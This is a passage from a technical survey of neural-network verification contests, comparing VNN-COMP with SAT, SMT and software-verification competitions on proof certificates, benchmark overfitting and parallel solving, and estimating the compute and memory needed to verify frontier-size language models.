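This argument assumes that the checker is correct. Marabou's original checker was an ordinary C++ program that used rounded arithmetic, so it could contain the same kinds of error as the verifier. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues therefore wrote a new checker in Imandra, a system for writing programs and proving theorems about them. The new checker uses exact arithmetic, and they proved that whenever it accepts a certificate, the equations and neuron constraints it received have no solution.

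This extra assurance takes much more computing time. On two sets of verification problems, the Imandra checker took an average of 4.56 to 4.76 times as long as Marabou's original verification and checking. Producing the certificates takes much less time. Isac and colleagues reported success on almost all of their ACAS Xu problems with little overhead, but those networks have only 300 neurons each.

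*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (2025), by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, two of whom develop NeuralSAT, introduces a certificate format that several verifiers can use. The certificate records the tree of cases created by fixing neurons as active or inactive, and the checker proves again that each final case contains no counterexample. Verifiers that split neurons already build this tree, so they need few changes to output it. However, the checker has to do more of the reasoning than one that receives the multipliers.

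α,β-CROWN could in principle produce a third kind of certificate. Its bounds depend on slopes $\alpha$ and multipliers $\beta$, and any values within the allowed ranges give a correct bound. A checker could therefore recompute each final bound from the stored values in exact arithmetic, without trusting the GPU search that found them.

A valid certificate may not prove the intended property of the network in use, for two reasons. First, the Imandra proof starts from the equations and limits that the checker receives, so if a program misreads the network or property file, the certificate can prove the wrong statement. Second, a certificate in exact arithmetic describes an ideal version of the network, without the rounding errors that Szász and colleagues exploited. Applying it to the network in use requires a separate limit on that network's rounding errors.

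### Why VNN-COMP does not require proofs yet

Kaulen et al. and Ladner et al. both call mandatory proofs for "unsat" verdicts a "longer term goal", although SAT solver contests already require proofs. Neither group explains the delay.

Few entrants could comply. Marabou, which has the best-developed certificates, did not take part in 2026. Its certificates also work only for networks that become linear once each neuron's state is fixed, and the softmax and multiplication in transformers stay nonlinear. They therefore couldn't settle ACT's unconfirmed verdicts on ViT, where a proof would be especially useful.

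Size is another obstacle, because a certificate grows with the number of cases. The quadrotor proof that took α,β-CROWN 22 hours involved 1.1 billion subproblems. If half of them were final cases and each needed a hundred multipliers of eight bytes, the certificate would fill 440 gigabytes. Checking would also add to the organisers' costs. At the ratio Desmartin and colleagues measured, six hours of verification could require more than 27 hours of checking.

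The organisers could start with optional certificates on benchmarks with small ReLU networks, such as ACAS Xu. They could also adopt a less demanding test from ACT, which runs a network on sample inputs and checks whether the values inside it stay within the limits that the verifier computed. A value clearly outside its limits reveals an error in the verifier, even if the final verdict is right. The test can't establish that a verdict is correct, but it needs neither a rival's counterexample nor a known answer.

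## The longer record of SAT, SMT and software verification contests

Contests for logic solvers and software verifiers are much older than VNN-COMP. Their organisers have faced the same problems, including overused benchmarks, tools tuned to the contest, and answers that are hard to check, and have tried several remedies.

SAT, short for satisfiability, is the question of whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. For example, the formula "($x$ or $y$) and (not $x$ or not $y$)" is true when $x$ is true and $y$ is false. Adding the clauses "($x$ or not $y$)" and "(not $x$ or $y$)" removes every solution. A SAT solver answers "sat" and gives a solution if one exists, or answers "unsat" if none does. Engineers translate questions about chips, software or plans into formulas that these solvers can work on. The first SAT contest took place in 1992, and the current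 annual series began in 2002.

SMT, or satisfiability modulo theories, extends the question to formulas with arithmetic and other theories. For example, "$x > 3$ and $y > 0$ and $x + y < 2$" has no solution. Verifying a ReLU network is an SMT problem because it combines linear arithmetic with a true-or-false choice for each neuron. SMT solvers compete annually in SMT-COMP.

Software verifiers check whether any run of a program can break a rule, for example by reading memory it should not or never stopping. SV-COMP has compared these tools since 2012. Its latest edition has 36,402 tasks with C programs, according to Beyer and Strejček (2026) in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*.

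### Rerunning old solvers

To measure progress, SAT researchers have run old and new solvers on the same instances. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, also tried to separate better algorithms from better hardware. They ran three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on two computers, one from 1999 with a 467-megahertz processor and one from 2019 with a 2.6-gigahertz processor. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 instances. These are the numbers solved:

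| Solver | Year | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 77 | 195 |
| Three old solvers together | | 158 | 240 |
| Three new solvers together | | 281 | 573 |

The new solvers on the old computer beat the old solvers on the new computer, by 281 to 240 out of a possible 600. The two teams tied on the number of instances that at least one of their solvers could solve, with 124 of 200 each.

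The share of the improvement due to algorithms depends on which change is counted first. Replacing both the solvers and the computer raised the total from 158 to 573, a gain of 415. If the new computer is counted first, it accounts for 82 of the gain and the new solvers for 333, or 80%. If the new solvers are counted first, they account for 123, or 30%, and the computer for 292. The order matters because new solvers benefit far more from a fast computer than old ones do. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (2023), by the same three researchers and Le Berre, cites the experiment as evidence that algorithmic progress "dominates", which is a stronger claim than these numbers support.

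Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023), in *The SAT Museum*, called the experiment "bogus", mainly because Fichte and colleagues had not checked the solvers' answers. On one instance without a solution, zChaff returned "sat" within a tenth of a second, and Grasp also returned "sat". Biere and colleagues found conflicting answers on nine instances for the old solvers on new hardware and on seven for the new solvers on old hardware. They write that correcting these answers makes the new solvers look much better.

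In their own experiment, Biere and colleagues ran 24 solvers dating from 1992 to 2022, most of them contest winners, on the same hardware. The solvers were tested on 2,000 instances from six contests, with a limit of 5,000 seconds. The researchers first fixed bugs in the old programs, after which no two solvers gave conflicting results. On all six sets, newer solvers generally solved more instances. Most years brought little improvement, but there was a jump every three to five years, such as around 2005, when solvers began to simplify formulas before searching. These results contradict a claim by some prominent researchers that SAT solving had seen no major breakthrough in nearly two decades. Biere and colleagues acknowledge that they all organise or enter the SAT Competition and so have an interest in showing progress.

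The biggest breakthrough in SAT solving, conflict-driven clause learning, came before the annual contests. Grasp introduced it, Chaff made it fast in 2001, and NeuralSAT later adapted it to neural networks. In the 2002 contest, only four of the 19 solvers used it. The contests then helped it spread, along with MiniSat, a short open-source solver that many later entrants extended. Similarly, branch and bound and CROWN existed before the first VNN-COMP.

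VNN-COMP could run a similar experiment now, while the installation scripts for its old entries still work. SAT researchers started too late to save every early solver. When Fichte and colleagues looked for the source code of the solver siege, its author had retired and the code seemed to be lost. Their copy of BerkMin, another early solver, would not run on a modern system.

### What more processors buy

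The SAT Competition has separate tracks for one processor core, for one large machine and, in some years, for a network of machines. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), by the research group behind the parallel solver Mallob, gives the winners' results for 2026. Froleyks, Heule and colleagues (2021), in *SAT Competition 2020*, give those for 2020. The fourth column multiplies the number of cores by the time limit:

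| Year | Cores | Time limit (seconds) | Core-hours allowed per instance | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 | 5,000 | 1.4 | 264 |
| 2020 | 32 | 5,000 | 44 | 283 |
| 2020 | 800 | 1,000 | 222 | 299 |
| 2026 | 1 | 5,000 | 1.4 | 276 |
| 2026 | 32 | 1,000 | 8.9 | 300 |
| 2026 | 800 | 200 | 44 | 301 |

In 2026, the winner solved 25 more instances, or 9%, with 32 times as much computing. Most of that gain came with the first 32 cores. Going from 32 cores to 800 added one instance, but the time limit was 200 seconds instead of 1,000, so the extra processors mainly made solving faster.

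That is expected for a problem whose difficulty can grow exponentially. If each extra variable doubles the work, 32 times the computing power covers only five more variables. Real instances are less regular, but those still unsolved after 5,000 seconds would often need far more time.

Better software on the same machines made a bigger difference. In 2026, the second-best solver on 32 cores solved 282 instances, six more than the best sequential solver but 18 fewer than Mallob. In 2020, Froleyks and colleagues found that combining a few sequential solvers, without any parallel computing, would have beaten every solver in the parallel track. The comparison between tracks is slightly unfair to the sequential solvers because they have to produce a proof for each "unsat" answer and the parallel ones don't.

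Neural network verifiers may gain more from extra hardware than SAT solvers do. Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues write that SAT solving "has not yet benefited from massive parallelization", whereas the bound propagation used in neural network verification suits GPUs very well. In the worst case, though, a verifier's running time still grows exponentially, as a SAT solver's does.

Large contests are also hard to run. The 800-core track did not take place in 2025 because it was too demanding for the organisers, according to a summary by the SAT Competition. In 2026 it had only one qualified entrant.

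### New instances from every entrant

Since 2017, each team in the SAT Competition's main track has had to submit 20 new instances, at least ten of which must take MiniSat more than a minute to solve. The 2025 call also requires that the team's own solver be able to solve these ten within an hour.

In 2020, 27 contributors submitted 1,260 instances. The organisers removed those that MiniSat solved in under ten minutes, which left 1,012, and then drew at most 14 from each contributor. One contributor had sent 393 and another 187, but the contest used only 14 from each. The final set had 300 new instances and 100 old ones.

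Under the limit, no contributor supplies more than 3.5% of the set. In VNN-COMP 2026, the α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, or 29% of the total score. VNN-COMP could adopt a similar limit without new technology, but it would need more people to propose benchmarks.

A team still knows its own instances in advance. Fourteen instances is more than the margin of 11 that separated the top two solvers in 2020, so the rule limits this advantage without removing it. The rule also requires a good deal of work from the teams, some of it wasted. For example, none of the 40 instances based on the puzzle game Flood-It made it into the 2020 set. New material has also become scarcer. In 2025, only 184 of the 400 instances were new submissions, while 116 were unused submissions from earlier years and 100 came from an anniversary track.

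The SAT Competition has other rules that VNN-COMP lacks. In 2020 its organisers could not compete, while Stanley Bak and Konstantin Kaulen, both VNN-COMP organisers, had entries in 2026. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025) and similar work showed how well AI-written solvers can do. The SAT Competition has since given AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers their own awards and excluded them from the regular prizes, according to its *Competition Tracks*. Under that rule, Vibecheck could not have taken second place in VNN-COMP's main ranking.

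### Proofs for "unsat" answers

When solvers disagreed, the early SAT contests checked the solution behind the "sat" answer, much as VNN-COMP does now. If that solution was invalid, the other solver's "unsat" answer remained unconfirmed.

A proof removes this uncertainty. The four clauses in the example at the start of this section have no solution, and three steps are enough to show it:

1. "$x$ or $y$" and "not $x$ or $y$" together imply $y$.
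2. "$x$ or not $y$" and "not $x$ or not $y$" together imply "not $y$".
3. $y$ and "not $y$" contradict each other.

Finding such steps can take hours, but a simple program can check each one. Proof methods of this kind existed in the early 2000s, but they required major changes to solvers and produced enormous files. More compact formats appeared in the 2010s, and by 2020 the main track required a proof for every "unsat" answer.

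The checks still catch many errors, even though the field has decades of experience. In 2020, the organisers disqualified six of the 64 solvers and configurations submitted to the main track for giving false solutions, and moved four more to another track because their proofs were invalid. A single wrong answer disqualifies a SAT solver, whereas a VNN-COMP verifier can keep its other points after hundreds of wrong verdicts.

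Checking proofs takes a lot of computing. The organisers allow 45,000 seconds for each proof, nine times the limit for solving the instance, and in 2020 a few proofs took longer. A solver gets no credit for a proof that the first checker can't confirm in time. A second checker, which researchers have proved correct, then examines the result. In 2020 it sometimes ran out of time or memory, but it never rejected a proof that the first had accepted.

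The requirement also forces solvers that use techniques without proof support into a separate experimental track. Parallel solvers are exempt because in 2020 nobody knew an efficient way for them to record proofs, but that is changing. *Mallob with Cascading Preprocessing in the SAT Competition 2026* (Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and colleagues, 2026) describes two entries, a "quick" version and a "safe" one that checks its proofs while it runs and uses a different underlying solver. SAtRes describes the safe version's results as significantly weaker.

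SMT contests have not gone as far as the SAT Competition in requiring proofs. In 2023, SMT-COMP had a track in which solvers could show their proofs, but it had no winners. None of the five tracks in SMT-COMP's 2026 rules is for proofs. Neural network verification is closer to SMT than to SAT, because its proofs must cover arithmetic as well as logic. VNN-COMP may therefore need longer than the SAT Competition did to make proofs mandatory.

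### Scrambled inputs

SMT-COMP takes its instances from a public library, so a solver could recognise an instance and look up the answer. To make this harder, the organisers scramble each instance, changing its text without changing its meaning. For example, "($a$ or $b$) and (not $b$ or $c$)" could become "(not $p$ or $q$) and ($p$ or $r$)". SMT-COMP had a scrambler by 2008 and has used a different one since 2011.

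That second scrambler had been in use for five years when Weber (2016) showed, in *Scrambling and Descrambling SMT-LIB Benchmarks*, that it failed to hide the original instances. He proposed an improved version for which finding the original is as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks of points and lines are the same apart from their labels. No known method solves every case of that problem in polynomial time.

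Scrambling can itself introduce errors. In *SMT-COMP 2015*, Weber (2015) told entrants that the scrambling program could turn valid instances into invalid ones. The corrected version gave different output in ten divisions of the contest, and the organisers had to repeat runs. They kept the method, and the SMT-COMP (2025) instances were also scrambled.

Early SAT contests also scrambled their inputs. In *The Effect of Scrambling CNFs*, Biere and Heule revisit scrambling as a way to make results more robust. They note that researchers comparing solvers rarely use cross-validation or other means of avoiding overfitting.

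Scrambling would offer less protection for neural networks. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their weights, changes the file but not the function it computes. A program could still recognise an ACAS Xu network by running it on a fixed input and comparing the output with a stored value. Scrambling also doesn't prevent a program from using settings that suit a whole family of instances.

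### Witnesses that other programs check

In SV-COMP, a software verifier usually has to support its answer with a witness. If the verifier reports an error, the witness describes how to reach it. If it reports that the program is correct, the witness gives facts from which another tool can reconstruct the proof.

For example, a program might start with $x = 0$ and repeatedly add 2, and the property to verify might be that $x$ never equals 7. Trying every possible number of repetitions would never end. The witness can instead be the statement that $x$ is always even. Another program then checks that this is true at the start, that adding 2 preserves it and that it rules out 7.

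Independent programs called validators do this checking, and a verifier normally earns points only if at least one of them confirms the witness. A correct proof earns 2 points and a correctly reported error 1, while a wrong proof loses 32 and a wrongly reported error 16. In both cases, guessing raises the expected score only if the guess has a better than 94.1% chance of being right, almost the same threshold as VNN-COMP's 93.75%. But SV-COMP's organisers have an expected answer for every task, so a wrong proof loses points even when no rival finds the error. SV-COMP also gives twice as many points for a proof as for an error, whereas VNN-COMP gives 10 points for either.

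The system needs a lot of computing and continual work on formats. In 2026 the validation track covered 229,118 witnesses for C programs. The organisers cut the time for checking a proof of correctness from 15 minutes to 5, a third of the time allowed for finding it, to encourage witnesses that are easier to check.

Large gaps remain, such as the lack of a suitable format for correctness proofs about memory safety or for some programs with arrays or floating-point numbers. In those categories, a verifier gets its points if its answer matches the expected one, with no evidence required. Validators can also be wrong. When the right verdict on a witness is unknown, the organisers accept it by vote if at least two validators reach a verdict and at least 75% of them agree.

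This gradual approach could suit VNN-COMP, which could likewise require certificates only where a suitable format exists.

### Evidence of overfitting

SAT developers openly use past contests to improve their solvers. Biere and colleagues describe how the 2022 winner was developed from the 2021 winner, which was developed from the 2020 winner. The 2022 winner's developers could test it on the 2021 instances but not on the 2022 instances. When Biere and colleagues reran both solvers, the 2022 winner did better on the 2021 instances, but their plot for the 2022 instances lists the 2021 winner first. The solvers are so similar that the difference may be very small, but overfitting would produce this pattern.

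Biere and colleagues respond that tuning can't explain the long-term trend, because recent solvers also do better on the 2002 instances, which their developers are unlikely to have tuned them for. This is a good argument that progress over 20 years is real, but it is less convincing for the small differences between one year's winner and the next.

Froleyks and colleagues also reply that when they ranked the 2020 solvers on the new instances alone, the same ones came out on top. However, 300 of the 400 instances in the full set were new, so the two rankings were bound to be similar.

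Even without overfitting, the exact ranking may mean little. Fawcett and Vallati (2023), in *Competitions in AI*, repeatedly drew new samples from contest results, recalculated the rankings, and found that small changes in the set of instances could change the order. In recent contests for SAT, planning and computer vision, they found frequent statistical ties and some pairs of solvers whose official order was reversed.

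Results from outside the contest show more clearly how far its rankings carry over. Biere and colleagues cite three comparisons with MiniSat, whose best-known version dates from 2008:

| Researchers | Instances | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dutertre | formulas from SMT problems | newer solvers beat MiniSat, but the contest's second-best solver came seventh |
| Kochemazov, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva | optimisation problems that call a solver repeatedly | winners from 2016 to 2020 beat MiniSat on only two families |
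| Biere, Froleyks and Wang | finding variables that have the same value in every solution | CaDiCaL beat MiniSat by a wide margin |

Progress in the contest therefore often helps elsewhere, but not always. The second case is the most worrying, because years of better contest results brought almost no improvement in a practical use of SAT solvers. That use involves solving a long series of related formulas, while the main track tests each formula separately, so the cause may be this difference in task rather than overfitting to particular instances.

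Contests also influence which problems solvers are good at. *Some thoughts about benchmarks for NMR* (2014) describes how bounded model checking, which looks for errors in the first steps of a system's operation, dominated SAT benchmarks from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s. Winning solvers could therefore be used directly in model checkers. As the benchmarks became more varied, the contest winner was no longer necessarily the best choice for model checking.

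*The Configurable SAT Solver Challenge (CSSC)* (2015) reports on contests in which an automated tool tuned each solver's settings for each family of instances. Such settings can exploit a family's peculiarities, so they may not help on other families, and they can even fail on new instances from the same family. On one family, the solver Clasp timed out on 93 test instances with its tuned settings and on 87 with its defaults. Yet across 100 random configurations, the rank correlation between training and test results was 0.98, so training results reliably separated good settings from bad ones even though the settings that looked best in training did worse than the defaults on the test instances.

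SV-COMP has the least protection against overfitting because its tasks and their expected answers are public. During a training phase, teams can repeatedly submit their software verifier, see its results and fix it. The organisers freeze the tasks about two weeks before this phase ends, then run the final versions of the verifiers on the same tasks. The 2025 edition had 33,353 C tasks, so if the organisers removed none, about 92% of the 2026 tasks were public a year earlier.

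The open approach serves two of the organisers' stated aims, which are to build a standard public benchmark suite and to let teams without enough computing power of their own get results on large sets of tasks. The set is large and varied, so it is hard to tune a tool for every task, and different tools can lead in different areas. In the SV-COMP (2026) results, CPAchecker won the category on reaching errors and Symbiotic won the one on memory safety. But the final scores measure performance on familiar programs, and Beyer and Strejček's rules include no hidden set to test how well the tools do on new ones.

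Organisers from 15 series of contests discussed these problems at a seminar in October 2025. Fichte, Järvisalo and colleagues report in *Competitions and Empirical Evaluations in Automated Reasoning* that panellists said benchmark sets often come from areas where current tools do well, and that reusing these sets encourages overfitting. Malte Helmert said that in automated planning, a problem domain is "effectively burned" once it has appeared in a contest. The panel recommended rotating benchmarks, asking entrants for new ones and giving researchers more credit for creating them. The participants agreed that no single method guarantees a fair and lasting contest, and left open how to reduce overfitting without using too many resources.

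### Whether trained networks have the structure that SAT solvers exploit

SAT is NP-complete, yet engineers routinely solve very large formulas. Model-checking instances with tens of thousands of variables became manageable around 2000, when clause learning solved them up to a hundred times faster than any other approach. Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues write that the usual explanation is a "hidden structure" in industrial formulas. Solvers still do badly on some random and cryptographic formulas.

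In a chip design, for example, each gate connects to only a few others, so choosing a few values often determines many more. When a set of choices leads to a contradiction, only a few of them may be the cause. The solver can then record a short rule that excludes a huge number of other combinations.

For neural networks to offer the same advantage, fixing a few neurons would have to settle most of the rest. Reluplex often found this in the ACAS Xu networks. Failed cases would also need short explanations that rule out many other cases. The evidence for this is mixed, since cutting planes helped greatly on one oval20 network but very little on CIFAR-100. Fully connected layers are one reason for doubt, because each neuron depends on every neuron in the layer before, which is very different from a chip.

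Any such structure would also have to appear in new and larger networks, not just those developers have studied. ReluSplitter shows that it can be fragile, since rewriting a network can make verification much slower without changing what the network computes.

Network designers have one advantage because they can train networks to be easier to verify. SAT users can only choose how to translate a problem into a formula, though a good translation can make it much easier to solve. Training can change the function itself, but the resulting networks are usually less accurate.

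SAT also had a steady supply of real problems from chip and software engineers, who knew what they wanted to prove and could use a better solver immediately. The Collins Aerospace benchmarks are a comparable case for neural networks, but for many other uses of these networks, nobody has written down a property worth proving.

Researchers could test directly whether training creates structure that helps verifiers. They could shuffle the weights within each layer of a trained network and compare how many cases a verifier needs to bound the outputs of the original and shuffled versions equally tightly. If the original needed far fewer, and the gap grew with network size, the comparison with SAT would be much stronger. Theory can't yet replace such experiments. Even for SAT, researchers have found features that correlate with fast solving, but none that guarantees it for the solvers people use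 in practice.

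## From competition networks to frontier size

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, are now mostly large language models. Developers usually publish the sizes of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 (2024) has 405 billion parameters, DeepSeek-V3 (2024) has 671 billion, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 (2025) has about a trillion. VGG-16, the largest network with a listed size in VNN-COMP 2026, has 138 million. Kimi K2 has about 7,000 times as many parameters as VGG-16 and about 13 million times as many as the ViT benchmark's transformers, which are closer in design to a language model than VGG-16 is.

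### Comparing more than parameters

The gap looks different for the number of inputs that a property leaves free and for the network's depth:

| Network | Parameters | Input numbers free to vary | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,305 | 5 | 6 hidden layers |
| ViT | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 2 or 3 transformer layers |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 16 layers with weights |
| Kimi K2 | about 1 trillion | about 7 million | 61 transformer layers |

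The figure of 7 million free numbers for Kimi K2 assumes a prompt of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model represents each token by 7,168 numbers, and the property would allow a small change to all of them. This is only about 48 times as many free numbers as in VGG-16, and the two networks differ even less in depth.

The sizes listed by Ladner and colleagues probably include a copying error. Their entry for YOLO gives up to 37 million parameters and at most 308 inputs, almost the same as their entry for NN4Sys, but each YOLO image contains 8,112 numbers.

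The size of the allowed change also matters, but larger changes don't always make verification harder. In Kaulen's test of six image classifiers, α,β-CROWN timed out on 14.3% of images for a wide network when each pixel could change by 2/255 of the brightness range. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of 8/255, it timed out on only 1.3%. Training for larger changes evidently made the network easier to analyse, but ordinary accuracy fell from 85.4% to 57.7%.

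Networks that verifiers handle well often have low accuracy. The two ViT networks classify 59.8% and 62.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while good ordinary classifiers exceed 95%. The networks verifiers handle well are therefore less capable than frontier models, as well as smaller.

The competition's closest approach to language models is safeNLP, but its proofs don't cover the language model. That model, Sentence-BERT, turns sentences into lists of numbers, and the verifier analyses only a separate classifier with 30 inputs and about 4,000 parameters. A proof covers every point in a box around the numbers for a sentence and some of its paraphrases, but other paraphrases may fall outside the box.

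### Why the parameter count misleads

Some VGG-16 properties allow only one pixel to change. The network's first layer computes 64 values at each position from a three-by-three patch of pixels. Changing one pixel can therefore affect at most 576 of that layer's 3.2 million neurons. The affected area grows in later layers, but much of the early network behaves as it would on a fixed image.

The lattice networks in TLL Verify Bench have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. Many of the weights are zero because the proposer combined separate paths into one fully connected network that more verifiers could read. α,β-CROWN solved all 32 instances, and its longer runs took about 7.5 seconds.

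In the extreme case, a property allows no change to the input, and verifying it means running the network once. Apart from rounding errors, someone could "verify" a trillion-parameter model this way today, so a record for the largest verified network means little without a description of the property.

### The VGG-16 record

Stanley Bak proposed the VGG-16 benchmark in 2022 to increase the size of the networks that verifiers analyse. Its 18 properties range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input numbers. These are the 2026 results, with times in seconds:

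| Verifier | Solved | Time for each of the first 15 instances | Last three instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 18 | 9 to 26 | 1,102, 1,051 and 1,103 |
| Vibecheck | 16 | 35 to 36 | 1,059, then two unsolved |
| PyRAT | 15 | 35 to 59 | none solved |
| NeuralSAT | 15 | 46 to 63 | none solved |

The other nine verifiers solved none. All 18 properties were proved, so the benchmark doesn't show whether a verifier could find a counterexample in a network of this size.

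α,β-CROWN's perfect result was also a narrow one. The average time limit was 1,200 seconds, and its last three proofs took between 88% and 92% of that. The jump from 26 seconds to more than 1,000 suggests that difficulty rises steeply somewhere between the easiest and hardest properties. A slightly harder set could have left several instances unsolved without any change in the network.

Recent progress on VGG-16 has probably been modest. It is one of six benchmarks, excluding ViT, that were in the extended track in 2024 and kept the same number of instances through 2026. α,β-CROWN solved 230 of the 249 instances in those six benchmarks in both 2024 and 2025, and 233 in 2026. It therefore solved at most three more VGG-16 instances in 2026 than in 2024, unless it got worse on another of the six.

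### Two extrapolations

From ACAS Xu in 2017 to VGG-16 in 2022, the largest network in this record grew by a factor of about 10,000, or 6.4 times a year. If growth continues at a factor of $g$ per year from a network with $N$ parameters, the time until verifiers reach a trillion is

$$\frac{\log(10^{12}/N)}{\log g}$$

years. The answer depends almost entirely on which years supply the growth rate:

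| Years used | Growth per year | Year in which the line reaches a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2022 | 6.4 times | about 2027 |
| 2017 to 2026 | 2.8 times | about 2035 |
| 2022 to 2026 | none | never |

Someone who drew the first line in 2022 would have expected the largest network in 2026 to have about 225 billion parameters. The largest was still VGG-16, so the forecast would have been about 1,600 times too high.

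The flat line since 2022 is no better as a forecast, because benchmark proposers choose the network sizes. The arrival of VGG-16, a well-known 2014 design with 138 million parameters, didn't mean that verifiers had just become able to handle networks of that size in general, and the lack of a larger network since then doesn't show that they couldn't handle one.

The competition's rules also discourage very large networks. Its newer GPU machine has 24 gigabytes of GPU memory, which the weights of a network with about 6 billion 32-bit parameters would fill, leaving no room for bounds. To get a network into the regular track, its proposer also needs votes from teams whose verifiers have to run it.

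### A series that could support a forecast

A sound forecast needs a series in which only the verifiers and the size of the network change. Researchers could train one design at many sizes, using the same data and training method. They would then test each year's verifiers on random images with the same allowed change and the same computing budget. The quantity to track would be

$$N^*(t) = \text{the largest size at which year } t\text{'s best verifier proves at least half of the properties}$$

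counting only properties that a standard attack fails to refute. The researchers would also need to report each network's accuracy, since a network that ignores its input is trivially robust.

α,β-CROWN first proved more than half of the ViT benchmark's properties in 2025, for transformers with roughly 75,000 parameters, although the benchmark's filter had removed the easiest images. This is close to a first data point, but nobody has a second one from the same design at a larger size, so a growth rate can't be calculated.

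Getting from 75,000 parameters to a trillion takes about 24 doublings. If $N^*$ doubled every year, verifiers would get there in about 24 years, and if it grew tenfold every year, in about seven. Even the slower rate would be a substantial achievement, because the proofs have to cover more layers as well as more neurons. A new method could break either trend. Vibecheck took only two months to build, so AI agents may let researchers try new methods much faster.

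### The cost of one pass

To estimate how much bound propagation would have to compute at frontier size, we can use a simplified model with 100 layers, each 100,000 neurons wide. It has $100 \times 100{,}000^2 = 10^{12}$ weights and 10 million neurons per token, or $10^{10}$ neurons for a prompt of 1,000 tokens.

Running the model takes one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token, or about $2 \times 10^{15}$ operations. Computing interval bounds takes about twice as many, because every neuron needs a lower and an upper limit.

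CROWN needs a separate backward pass for each hidden neuron to bound it tightly. Each pass covers half the network on average, so computing both the lower and upper bounds for one neuron takes about as much compute as one forward pass through the whole model. The full calculation therefore takes about as much compute as $10^{10}$ forward passes, one for each neuron.

The times below assume a GPU that sustains $10^{14}$ operations per second and ignore the time needed to move data:

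| Calculation for one prompt | Operations | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | $2 \times 10^{15}$ | 20 seconds |
| Interval bounds on every neuron | $4 \times 10^{15}$ | 40 seconds |
| One CROWN bound on the output, if hidden limits are known | $2 \times 10^{15}$ | 20 seconds |
| CROWN bounds on every hidden neuron | $2 \times 10^{25}$ | 6,300 years |

The last figure is about half of the $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations that Meta reported for training its largest Llama 3.1 model. That much computation would take about 23 days on 100,000 GPUs. A large AI company could afford to do it once, but the computation would cover only a small neighbourhood of one prompt.

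The estimate for CROWN is probably too high, judging by VGG-16. That network has about 13.6 million neurons and takes about $3.1 \times 10^{10}$ operations to run, so the same formula gives $4 \times 10^{17}$ operations. The competition's newer GPU would need nearly four hours for these at its maximum rated speed, yet α,β-CROWN took at most 18 minutes. Verifiers can save work because each neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only a small patch of the image. They can also skip neurons already shown to be stable by a method that takes less compute.

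The first saving is smaller for language models, because attention layers connect each token to all the earlier ones. This still takes roughly half the computation of connecting every pair of tokens, but the simplified model leaves out the computation needed to bound attention itself.

Kimi K2 and many other large models save computation by using only some of their parameters for each token. Each layer of Kimi K2 routes each token to 8 of 384 groups of neurons, called experts, so the model uses about 32 billion of its trillion parameters per token. A verifier gets the full saving only if it can prove that every allowed input selects the same experts. Otherwise, it has to consider every expert that an allowed input might select.

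### Fitting the calculation into memory

A trillion weights take 4 terabytes at 32 bits each, so the calculation would have to run on many GPUs. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts two methods used to train large models to the software behind α,β-CROWN.

Tensor parallelism divides both the weights and the matrices that hold the linear bounds. With two GPUs, it cut peak memory on a wide network from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes per GPU. Fully sharded data parallelism divides only the stored weights and briefly reassembles each layer when the calculation reaches it. The bounds were identical to those from a single GPU, but peak memory on wide networks fell by only 34% to 39%.

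Their formula for the second method shows why adding GPUs eventually stops helping. With $d$ layers of width $h$, $P$ GPUs, and $C$ bound matrices in memory at once, each GPU has to hold about

$$h^2\left(\frac{d}{P} + 1 + C\right)$$

numbers. More GPUs shrink only the first term. In the simplified frontier model, $h^2$ numbers take up 40 gigabytes, so with $C$ between 1 and 4 each GPU would need at least 80 to 200 gigabytes for a single token, however many GPUs there were. A verifier could bound fewer neurons at a time to save memory, but the total amount of calculation would stay the same.

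These figures are rough. For two GPUs and four layers, the formula predicted savings of 12% to 21%, well below the savings Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured. They attribute the difference to memory overheads that the formula leaves out. They did not test more than two GPUs.

### What looser bounds add

Interval bounds are affordable even at frontier size, but they quickly become too loose to prove anything. Vorobyov and Ilyushin's version of tensor parallelism shows how quickly, because it uses intervals for some of the hidden neurons to avoid communication between GPUs. They compared its output bounds with those of ordinary CROWN on three classifiers of handwritten digits, each 256 neurons wide:

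| Layers | Largest error in a lower bound | Largest error in an upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00000006 | 0.00000006 |
| 4 | 5.64 | 3.98 |
| 6 | 792 | 750 |

All the bounds were still correct, but an error of several hundred is far larger than the differences between class scores that a robustness proof usually depends on. Two more layers made the error at least 140 times as large.

In theory, the width of interval bounds can grow in proportion to $\rho^k$ over $k$ layers, where $\rho$ depends on the absolute values of the weights. If $\rho$ were 2, 100 layers would widen the bounds by a factor of about $10^{30}$. Transformers rescale their values in every layer, which keeps them from growing without limit. But bounds that include every value the rescaling permits are no more useful than enormous ones.

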